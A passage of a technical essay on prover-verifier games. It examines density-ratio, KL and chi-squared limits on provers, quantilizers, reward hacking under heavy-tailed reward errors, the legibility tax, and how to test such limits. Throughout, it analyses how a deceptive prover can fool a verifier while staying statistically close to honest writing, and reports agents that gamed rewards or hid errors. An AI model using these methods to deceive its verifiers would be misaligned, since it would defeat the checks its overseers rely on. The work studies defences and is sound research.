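The limit is a strong assumption about the prover because it restricts how often the prover can be wrong. If the honest writer makes a mistake in 0.5% of solutions, a prover that is always wrong writes wrong solutions 200 times as often, so it breaks a limit of C = 100 however natural its writing is. The bound applies even to a verifier that accepts everything. In that case B is the set of all wrong solutions, and the prover is wrong at most 100 × 0.5% = 50% of the time. A better verifier lowers the bound only by making h(B) smaller.

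Nobody can check this limit by reading an argument, because the ratio depends on the prover's probability of writing it. Even someone who can compute such probabilities can't do so for every possible text. It is easier to build the prover so that the limit always holds.

### Provers that meet the limit by design

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described one such design in a 2016 workshop paper on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks them by a score. It then picks at random from the top share q instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. With q = 0.01, the eligible actions have a total base probability of 1%. The quantilizer scales this up to 100%, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains,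 the expected harm from relying on it is therefore at most 100 times the expected harm from relying on the base distribution. If the base distribution is honest writing and the harm is a fooled verifier, this is the density-ratio guarantee with C = 100.

Taylor also proved that this is the best possible guarantee if one knows only the average hidden harm under the base distribution. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability the strategy raised the most, so the guarantee depends only on the largest ratio. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the proof and shows that it needs a cap on hidden benefits. If hidden benefits and harms can both be of any size, a quantilizer has no guarantee, because huge benefits can offset huge harms in the average. This problem does not arise for a verifier, since each text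 either fools it or does not.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, including a pinball game. On all three tasks, they beat agents that simply maximised the score, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one, for which the theory gives no guarantee. These quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best human attempts, so they only approximated the distribution in the proof. A prover trained to roughly respect a density-ratio limit would also only approximate it.

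Picking the best of n samples is simpler. The honest writer produces n solutions, and the prover picks one to show to the verifier. A given text is among the n with probability 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, where h is the honest writer's probability of writing it, so the prover can't show it more often than that. This probability is never more than n times h. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same expression to bound how far the procedure drifts from its starting model. The argument also works for the whole set B. With n = 100 and a fooling rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of the solutions is a fooling text is 0.995%. The prover can't exceed that rate even if it recognises every fooling text and always picks one when it can.

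The cap has to cover the whole text, because the tokens' ratios multiply. A limit of 1.1 on each token's ratio allows a ratio of 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, over 500 tokens. To keep the whole text's ratio at 100, the limit for each token would have to be about 1.009.

### Why a small average drift proves little

Developers usually limit drift with KL divergence, as in the penalty that Kirchner and colleagues used when they trained provers. It is the average logarithm of the same ratio, taken over the texts that the prover writes:

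$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, h) = \sum_z p(z \mid x) \ln \frac{p(z \mid x)}{h(z \mid x)}.$$

A density-ratio limit of C keeps the KL divergence at or below ln C, because the divergence is an average of log ratios and none of them can exceed ln C. A limit on the KL divergence does not imply a limit on the density ratio, and a prover can have a modest KL divergence while deceiving the verifier every time.

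Suppose the prover writes only texts that fool the verifier, in the same relative proportions as the honest writer produces them by accident. The prover is 10,000 times as likely as the honest writer to produce each of these texts, so the KL divergence is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Over 500 tokens, this is 0.018 nats per token. The divergence would be slightly larger if, at every token, the honest writer chose between two words with equal probability and the prover chose one of them 60% of the time.

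Harmless habits count toward the same limit on divergence from the honest writer. If the prover always opens with a phrase that the honest writer uses half the time, this adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Fourteen independent habits of this kind add 9.7 nats, more than constant deception does. The total therefore doesn't show how much of the divergence comes from deception.

The least KL divergence with which a prover can reach a fooling rate of a, when the honest writer's rate is b, is

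$$a \ln \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \ln \frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

For b = 1 in 10,000, this gives the following minimums.

| Prover's fooling rate | Least density ratio C | Least KL for the whole text | Per token, over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.036 nats | 0.00007 nats |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.60 nats | 0.0012 nats |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3.9 nats | 0.008 nats |
| 100% | 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 0.018 nats |

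To guarantee a fooling rate of at most 1%, the KL budget would have to be 0.036 nats for the whole text. That is about a twentieth of the KL divergence that one harmless habit adds, so a useful prover could hardly stay within it.

Best-of-n selection illustrates how much information the average discards. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds its KL divergence by ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. Best-of-100 selection fools the verifier at most 1% of the time, but a different prover with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats could fool it 47% of the time.

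The effect of a KL penalty also depends on what the training rewards. With a penalty of weight β, the best possible prover for a reward r(z) has the distribution

$$p(z \mid x) \propto h(z \mid x)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

If the reward is 1 for every accepted text and 0 for the rest, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted text by the same factor. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) points out that the share of wrong answers among accepted texts then stays the same as in the starting model. A prover trained only for acceptance would therefore be fairly safe if training reached this optimum. But if the reward is 1 only for texts that are both wrong and accepted, the formula raises the probability of these fooling texts alone. With β = 0.1, each becomes e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely relative to the other texts, and the fooling rate rises from 0.01% to 69%.

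Real training may not reach the optimum even in the first case. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training lowered this share to 2.5%. When all the problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share rose to 16% on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half of them ended below the starting share. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average. The model uses the same parameters for all problems, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes that answer more likely on the others.

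### Rare errors of enormous size

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives every accepted text the same reward. A reward model's score may have no upper limit, which allows another kind of failure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as the sum of a text's true quality and an error. They call the error *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a prover can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its texts are no better than before.

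The prover can raise its average score while staying close to the honest writer by occasionally writing texts with enormous scoring errors. Suppose that the chance of an error above t in the honest writer's texts is 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur in one text in a billion. If the prover writes such texts 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 10 points or more, and its divergence from the honest writer is 0.15 nats. With errors above a million, it can get the same gain from one text in 100,000, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the tail is exponential instead, so that the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, either strategy requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

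A more hopeful theorem applies when quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit. The best prover's true quality then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, and weaker assumptions that sound sufficient are often not. For example, a score can be right on average at every level of quality but have errors only on middling answers. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers.

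To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The team also used a faster relative of GCG to search for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

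This result is moderately reassuring about those two models. A stronger search might have found much higher scores, as the later gibberish attack did on another reward model, though such texts are also very improbable. The result doesn't make a KL budget safe for a verifier that accepts or rejects, because the prover that deceives it every time at a KL divergence of 9.2 nats doesn't need heavy tails.

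### Close to an imitator, but not to the person

The calculations so far treat h as the honest writer's actual distribution, but people usually have only a model trained to imitate that writer. Training strongly penalises the model for giving low probability to something the writer does write, but only weakly for giving some probability to things the writer would never write.

Suppose that an imitator copies a person exactly 99% of the time and otherwise writes arguments that the person would never write. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is −ln 0.99, or only 0.01 nats. A prover can write only those other arguments and still give each one at most 100 times the probability that the imitator gives it. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for KL divergence, that the prover can be infinitely far from the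 person even if both are close to the imitator.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that matches the person's behaviour so far, there is a slightly longer one that acts the same way until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. Both programs fit the data equally well, so the data can't change their relative weights. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the longer program keeps about a billionth of the shorter one's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to seeking reward, and its total divergence from the imitator will be at most about 21 nats, however long it continues and however strongly the person would object.

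More data hardly solves this, because the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows extremely slowly as the data grow. The theorem matters only where nearly maximal reward is a bad outcome. It also applies to an imitator that no real computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model.

The experiment used Mixtral, a language model with public weights, as the imitator. An agent playing a teacher received reward for positive sentiment in the replies of a student played by Mixtral. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget.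 With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time.

Even the 10-nat agent was probably much further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Ten nats correspond to behaviour that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stonewall a student even that often. GPT-3.5 also rated Mixtral's own conversations better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

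Cohen and colleagues then made the conversations longer without raising the total KL budget. The average KL divergence per token fell, but silences were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They therefore recommend tracking the total rather than the average. A false premise near the start of an argument, like the wrong quotient in the paint solution, can work the same way as the first silence.

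As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible programs and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. If three programs give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. With suitable settings, the set is very likely to contain the program that describes the person. In that case the cautious imitator, g, never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, and limits on the ratio carry over:

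$$p(z \mid x) \le C\, g(z \mid x) \le C\, h(z \mid x).$$

KL budgets also carry over, but they guarantee as little about deception as they would with the real person's distribution. When the programs disagree, their lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. It asks less often over time. The exact method is impossible to compute in practice, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest using a collection of models in place of the set of programs, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a failure could be catastrophic, because the collection might miss an important possibility.

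### A penalty on the ratio itself

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2(p \,\|\, h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\!\left[\frac{p(z \mid x)}{h(z \mid x)} - 1\right].$$

This averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, so texts with huge ratios count for much more. For the prover that always writes fooling texts, the KL divergence is 9.2 but the chi-squared divergence is 9,999. A standard inequality turns a chi-squared budget into a bound on the fooling rate:

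$$p(B) \le h(B) + \sqrt{\chi^2\, h(B)\,(1 - h(B))}.$$

A density-ratio limit of 100 implies a chi-squared divergence of at most 99 and a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats. If an honest writer would fool the verifier 1 time in 10,000, the ratio limit keeps the prover's fooling rate at or below 1%. The chi-squared limit alone gives a bound of 10%, and the KL limit alone gives 57%.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own theorem is about scores. Let r be the correlation between the score and true quality in the base model's behaviour. If the trained model never does anything that the base model would never do, and gains are in standard deviations, then

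$$\text{gain in quality} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With r = 0.8, a score gain of 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the theorem guarantees that quality rose by at least 0.375. With a divergence of 9, the lower bound falls to −0.375, so quality may have fallen. Using the theorem requires knowing r, which requires measuring true quality for some of the base model's behaviour.

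In the team's language-model experiment, a small reward model gave the score and a larger one stood in for true quality. Training without a penalty lowered quality from 16.37 to 9.16. With each penalty at its best setting, quality was 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under chi-squared, a small difference given how much the KL runs varied. Laidlaw and colleagues saw larger improvements in simulations such as blood-sugar control when they penalised unusual situations that a policy caused rather than just unusual actions, but the two penalties are the same for a single written argument.

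*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a version that prepares for the worst true reward compatible with the correlation. But no divergence can distinguish an unusual text that is deceptive from one that is just better than usual. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any weight on a KL or chi-squared penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe starting policy and one that exploited the faulty reward. The tests used four small simulated worlds. With one kind of policy, no weight produced this ranking in any of ten runs in three of the worlds.

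### If no test can tell the difference

The strictest naturalness limit would admit only deceptive arguments that nobody can tell from honest ones. Suppose that every feasible test, meaning any affordable procedure that reads an argument and answers yes or no, gives the same answer on both kinds except for a difference of at most δ in how often it says yes. The verifier is such a test, so

$$\left| P(\text{accept} \mid \text{deceptive}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{honest}) \right| \le \delta.$$

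If the verifier accepts 95% of honest arguments and δ is 1%, it accepts at least 94% of deceptive ones. Any improvement in completeness then makes soundness worse by almost as much. Under a limit this strict, the verifier would face deceptive arguments that it can't reject without rejecting honest ones almost as often.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a related result about training. Training responds only to the verdicts, so the complete record of a run, including every answer, every verdict and the model's probabilities, looks the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. A monitor with this record therefore cannot detect accepted errors. No correction based on the record, including a penalty for drift, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

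The proof allows for every way of labelling the accepted answers as right or wrong. A monitor that can do arithmetic could rule out most of these labellings for the paint problem, but only by using information from outside the record. Moya and colleagues add such information through *audits*, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. They prove that a correction based on audits can reduce accepted errors while increasing correct answers, provided it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for errors.

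A workable naturalness limit therefore has to restrict style, and the verifier has to check something else. For example, the limit could require that a small classifier can't tell deceptive arguments from honest ones by their wording and layout, and the verifier could redo calculations or consult records that the classifier doesn't have.

This gives up most of the density-ratio guarantee. If s(z) is the style of a text, a limit on style requires only that

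$$p(s \mid x) \le C\, h(s \mid x) \quad \text{for every style } s,$$

and does not restrict how often the prover is wrong within a style. Honest writers may get nearly all their solutions in plain schoolroom prose right, but a prover can write in the same prose and get every one wrong. To reject the paint solution, the verifier has to divide 1,150 by 400.

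## What does the constraint cost honest provers?

A naturalness limit can be expensive even if it never stops a deception, because honest people and models also write strange things. If the limit only describes which texts the verifier's developers vouch for, a careful user has to check everything else some other way or do without it. If a filter enforces the limit, honest provers lose some correct arguments outright. Let A be the set of texts that the filter allows. A correct argument z from an honest prover then gets through with probability

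$$P(\text{accept}) = P(z \in A)\; P(v = 1 \mid z \in A).$$

If the filter passes 95% of such arguments and the verifier accepts 95% of those, completeness falls to about 90%.

This average can hide large differences between provers. Suppose the filter flags 5% of honest arguments, all from the tenth that are written mostly in formulas. Provers who write that way would have half their honest arguments flagged.

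### Notation, code and second-language writing

Some honest arguments contain hardly any prose. In July 2026 the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the announcement was 216 characters long. The counterexample is a single map, so a reader can check it by calculation. A perplexity cap fitted to ordinary prose could easily reject a text like this, and could reject computer code just as easily.

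Technical vocabulary can also raise the perplexity of an honest argument. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) gives the example of a materials-science abstract that proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis. Llama 3 8B gave the token "distort" a probability of about two in a million, a surprisal of 13 nats. If the other nine tokens in a 10-token window average 3 nats, that token raises the window's perplexity from 20 to 55.

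The best-known evidence suggests that second-language writing tends to have low perplexity, though one might expect the opposite. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) describes a test of seven detectors of machine-written text. The detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, but they wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

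A follow-up experiment in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) suggests that simple vocabulary was part of the cause. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays, their perplexity fell and the detectors flagged significantly more of them. An upper cap on perplexity would therefore have accepted the essays that every detector flagged, but a typicality rule, which also excludes text that is too predictable, might have rejected them. Spelling mistakes raise perplexity, so a learner's text could break either bound. Dialect writing may be more likely to exceed an upper cap if its words and constructions are rare in the reference text, as Finnish was in the word-pair counts, but this is a guess.

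### Good moves that people rarely make

The best-known example of a good but improbable choice is a move in the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo had first learned how people play from thousands of expert games, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* explains, and then improved by playing against itself. In the second game it played move 37, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human, according to Google's account of the match.

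DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators at first took AlphaGo's move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. A rule against moves that people would play less than once in 1,000 times would have excluded it, and a panel of experts asked whether it looked like sensible play might have rejected it too. The same rule would have excluded Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game and which Google also put at 1 in 10,000.

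A cap on the average over a whole game would not have excluded either move, because the other moves dilute its effect, as the rest of a long solution dilutes the effect of a single wrong number. A limit sensitive enough to exclude the wrong number would also exclude the brilliant move.

Improbability still has some value as a warning, since most moves that experts almost never play are presumably bad. But a Go player learns from the result of the game whether an odd move worked, while a verifier has to judge an odd argument without any such result.

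Zhang and Evans computed the perplexity of more than two million research paper abstracts, using language models trained before each paper came out so that the models could not have memorised it. Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity than average, and so did papers that a panel of 11 scientists had nominated as surprising. In the natural and social sciences, a paper's odds of appearing in the most prestigious 5% of journals rose by at least 72% with each unit of log perplexity, and its odds of appearing in the least prestigious 5% rose by at least 65%. In the arts and humanities, high-perplexity papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

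A strict perplexity cap on scientific abstracts would therefore exclude a disproportionate share of both the best and the worst work. But perplexity is only loosely related to quality. Among about 8,000 conference papers, its correlation with reviewers' ratings was as low as 0.03 under one of the models, so a lenient cap would probably exclude few good papers.

### New ideas in ordinary words

A perplexity limit is a smaller obstacle to a new argument when the surprise lies in its wording than when it lies in its ideas, because an author can change the wording. To see which of the two perplexity reflects, Zhang and Evans replaced more and more of an abstract's words with synonyms. The perplexity settled less than half a standard deviation from its original value, and they conclude that it mainly reflects content. However, swapping synonyms leaves the sentence structure and most of the terminology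 in place, so the test is weak evidence about how much a thorough rewrite could lower perplexity.

Some very surprising recent results in mathematics are written in readable prose. The Heil–Ramanathan–Topiwala conjecture says, roughly, that one cannot combine finitely many copies of a well-behaved function, each shifted in time and frequency, so that they cancel out. In August 2026, four mathematicians disproved it with the help of AI, using 12 copies. Tao, who had once briefly tried the problem, praises them in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026) for writing the final arguments by hand and adding a readable overview.

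Content and wording are easier to separate in a proof from December 2026. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a generalization of Euclidean space) maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the trivial one that contains only zero. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found an operator that does not. The paper is five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). The proof also has a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Go Check Yourself rebuilt that version from scratch, and three separate checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

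Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile improved the paper's presentation, which did not put the result at risk because the checkers read the Lean code, not the prose. A reference model trained on ordinary writing might assign that code a very low probability. But a machine can check the code more reliably than any other part of the work, so it would make little sense to apply a naturalness limit to it.

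Other machine-found mathematics has been harder to read. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, say that OpenAI's write-ups of its results "can be difficult to understand", and invite other mathematicians to help improve them. A verifier applying a limit based on human judgment might reject such a write-up at first and accept the same proof after a volunteer has rewritten it. This would delay the proof's acceptance and take up the volunteer's time.

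### The legibility tax

The drawbacks described so far affect finished arguments, but a model can also lose accuracy because it has to write in a way that others can check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. It happens because a language model does much of its reasoning in the text it writes, so restricting the text can restrict the reasoning. In their experiments, the prover trained to satisfy a small verifier solved about 60% of grade-school problems. The prover trained only to be correct solved about 80%, but its solutions had become unreadable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports these figures.

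Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the tax. One text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation, and they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read. They also warn that pressure on the working itself might teach a model to hide its intentions, which would be worse than losing a few percentage points of accuracy.

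Evidence from newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, is mixed. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of working from 12 models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They showed two much weaker models progressively longer opening parts of successful chains and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. They averaged this success rate over all the lengths to measure how useful the working is to a weaker reader.

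More accurate models tended to write less useful working, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B came first in accuracy, at 81%, and eleventh in usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in usefulness, and DeepSeek-R1 was fourth in accuracy and third in usefulness. The correlation between the 12 models' overall rankings on the two measures is only about −0.17. According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing models rank lowest. That description fits GPT-OSS-120B much better than the other two.

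Working can be natural and still be hard to use. Roytburg and colleagues mention the extreme case of working that consists only of "the answer is 5". This is good English, so any perplexity cap fitted to prose would probably allow it, but it gives a verifier nothing to check.

### Letting one model solve and another explain

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by having a second model turn the first one's working into a clear proof. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a *solver* only to get the right answer, then kept it fixed. A *translator* reads the solver's working and writes a new solution for the verifier. It must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role. The translator and verifier train in alternation for eight rounds, much as the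 prover and verifier did in the original game.

The solver and translator started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems they had not trained on.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
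| Ordinary game, in which one model solves and explains | 22.3% |

The tax has almost disappeared: the translator gave the same answer as the solver in 99.8% of cases. This is less impressive than it looks, because the translator's instructions include that answer for it to copy. The hard part is making the solutions easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this on people. They report only that the rewrites generally became shorter and more structured.

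The 22.3% is also a harsh comparison. It implies a much larger tax than Kirchner and colleagues found, but Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm. They acknowledge that the single model might have done better if allowed to reason before writing its proof, which would have given it some of the same separation between solving the problem and explaining the solution.

Kim and Lee prove that the rewriting could not hide errors if training reached its ideal end point, where the verifier rejects every wrong solution, but real training stops short of that. The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator must then write a clear argument for a wrong answer. During training, the translator lost reward for making such arguments especially convincing, but this required knowing which answers were wrong. The faithfulness score compares only final answers,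 so it doesn't penalize the translator for hiding a contradiction that would have alerted a reader of the original working.

One of their printed examples shows how this might happen. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver multiplies to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. The faithful translator's final version multiplies to get 126 and then states the answer as 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but states the answer as 126. Both read like tidy school solutions, and a verifier has to notice the missing addition and do it itself to tell which is right.

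In this case the rewrite dropped a correct step, but it could just as easily drop a faulty one. Giving the verifier the solver's original working alongside the rewrite would help, though the verifier would have more to read. The volunteers who rewrite OpenAI's proofs face a similar risk. Huiberts (2026) says in *This is normal bad work* that OpenAI's papers contain errors serious enough for retraction. An editor who improves the wording without checking the mathematics would make such errors harder to spot.

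### Refusing or checking more closely

A filter can send the arguments it flags for closer checking instead of refusing them. Suppose that honest provers submit 10,000 correct arguments and the filter flags 5% of them. Refusing the flagged arguments would lose 500 correct ones. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, and if the reviewers accepted 95%, only 25 would be lost. If the filter instead flagged 8.9% of the arguments, the rate at which the windowed jailbreak filter flagged ordinary instructions, there would be 890 to review.

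If there are also 100 wrong arguments and the filter flags 40 of them, refusing every flagged argument stops all 40 but rejects 12.5 correct arguments for each wrong one. The verifier might have rejected most of those 40 without the filter. If it would have rejected 36, the filter stops only four more errors and rejects 125 correct arguments for each. If reviewers instead check the flagged arguments more closely and miss 5% of errors, they accept two of the 40 wrong arguments, along with 475 correct ones that refusal would have rejected. Whether closer checking is better than refusal depends on how much harm an accepted error does.

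Checking text above the threshold more closely, instead of rejecting it, gives up the filter's guarantee against that text. The reviewers then have to be sound against strange text, so a second model with the same weaknesses as the first would be a poor choice. A deceptive prover could also submit a lot of strange text to keep the reviewers busy.

Academic publishing uses both approaches. Huiberts notes that a journal responds to a badly explained proof with "revise and resubmit", while a conference rejects it. Asking for a rewrite moves the work from the reviewer to the prover, and rewriting takes little effort when the prover is a language model. Rewriting helps most with odd wording, since a new idea may stay surprising however well the prover explains it. It also gives a deceptive prover more attempts. If each version has an independent 1% chance of fooling the verifier, the chance that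 at least one of 20 versions succeeds is 18%, so the number of resubmissions needs a limit.

Many of the extra reviews don't need 20 minutes of a person's time, because a program can check a proof in Lean or multiply out a polynomial map, however low a probability a language model assigns to the text. Reviewers would still have to assess the arguments that only a person can judge. If the pattern in Zhang and Evans's papers holds here, these will include a disproportionate share of the best arguments.

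## How can one test whether the constraint is doing any work?

A limit that hinders honest provers should also stop some deception. To find out whether it does, researchers can train deceptive provers against the same verifier with and without the limit and compare the false acceptance rates. They need problems with known answers to tell which accepted arguments are wrong.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, ran similar experiments but varied the verifier instead of the limit. A program allowed or blocked requests based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a language model explained each decision by citing features. There were only 124,416 possible cases, so the team could compute exactly which features mattered in each. They trained the same model for 150 steps against each of several flawed verifiers, while an exact checker scored every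 output. One flawed verifier tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. By the end, it gave the model's explanations 0.94 out of 1, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Without the exact checker, the training would have looked like a success. The model had learned to cite unnecessary features, in one case eight when three were enough.

### Fixing the limit first

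The researchers should choose the reference model, the window length and the threshold before they train any deceptive prover, using only honest arguments of the kind the verifier will read. For example, they could set the threshold so that 99% of these arguments pass, then check that figure on held-out honest arguments. If they chose the threshold after seeing the attacks, they could set it to exclude them.

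Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *SCI-Defense*, a study of product listings written to manipulate a language model that ranks them. They used a fifth of their search queries to choose thresholds, aiming to flag at most 1% of honest listings. On the remaining queries, they flagged 1.2%. They changed the design once after seeing test results, but disclosed this and reported both versions.

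A filter can reduce false acceptance just by refusing many inputs, so the share of honest text that passes matters. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) put filters in front of model judges that scored translations. Without a filter, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. The table compares each filter with one that refuses the same share of inputs at random.

| Filter | Honest inputs accepted | Attacks that still succeed | With random refusal instead |
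|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | 43% | 28% | 26% |
| Windowed perplexity | 40% | 22% | 24% |
| A language model asked to spot attacks | 67% | 27% | 40% |

The last column is the success rate without a filter multiplied by the share of honest inputs accepted. The comparison is rough because the results varied widely between the six translation directions, but it suggests that the perplexity filters did little more than refuse most inputs, whereas the language model could distinguish some attacks from honest text.

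### Two provers with equal effort

The two deceptive provers should start from the same model and train on the same problems for the same number of steps. The only difference should be that one prover's arguments count as rejected if they break the limit. Filtering the unconstrained prover's arguments afterwards is not enough, because adaptive attacks on jailbreak filters often succeeded where unadapted ones had failed.

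A comparison between two attacks can mislead when both their search methods and their rules differ. TextFooler's inventors had reported that their attack, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded more often than an older one, GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same rules, the older search method did slightly better, at 95.0% against 91.1% under loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones, so TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser rules. GeneticAttack also queried the classifier at least 40 times as often, so researchers who compare methods at equal effort have to specify whether effort means training steps, queries or computing time.

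Suppose that each trained prover then argues for wrong answers to 1,000 new problems. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Invented outcome | Wrong arguments accepted without the limit | Wrong arguments accepted with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |
| B | 900 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |

In outcome A, the limit has almost no effect. The drop of 5 percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably a real difference between these two provers, but the limited prover still fools the verifier 85% of the time. Its 850 successes show that the verifier is not sound against arguments within the limit.

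In outcome B, the limit excludes most of the arguments this kind of prover would otherwise use. The verifier still accepts 40 wrong arguments within the limit, so it is not sound there, and someone should read those arguments to see what they have in common. The number may also be low because the limited prover trained badly.

Arunkumar and colleagues ran into two such problems. One of their verifiers soon gave every output full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. The same would happen if a verifier rejected all of a limited prover's early attempts, because training needs some attempts to score better than others. They also report that a standard training library saved unchanged models without warning. A fault like this in the limited run could produce outcome B even with the verifier from outcome A.

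Researchers can guard against this by training the limited prover against another verifier that they know accepts natural-looking wrong arguments. If the prover fails there too, its failure against the verifier under test is little evidence that the verifier is strong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much evidence a failure provides. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against a weak verifier and 10% against a strong one, one failure multiplies the odds that the verifier is strong by nine. If the success rates are 90% and 85%, it multiplies them by only 1.5.

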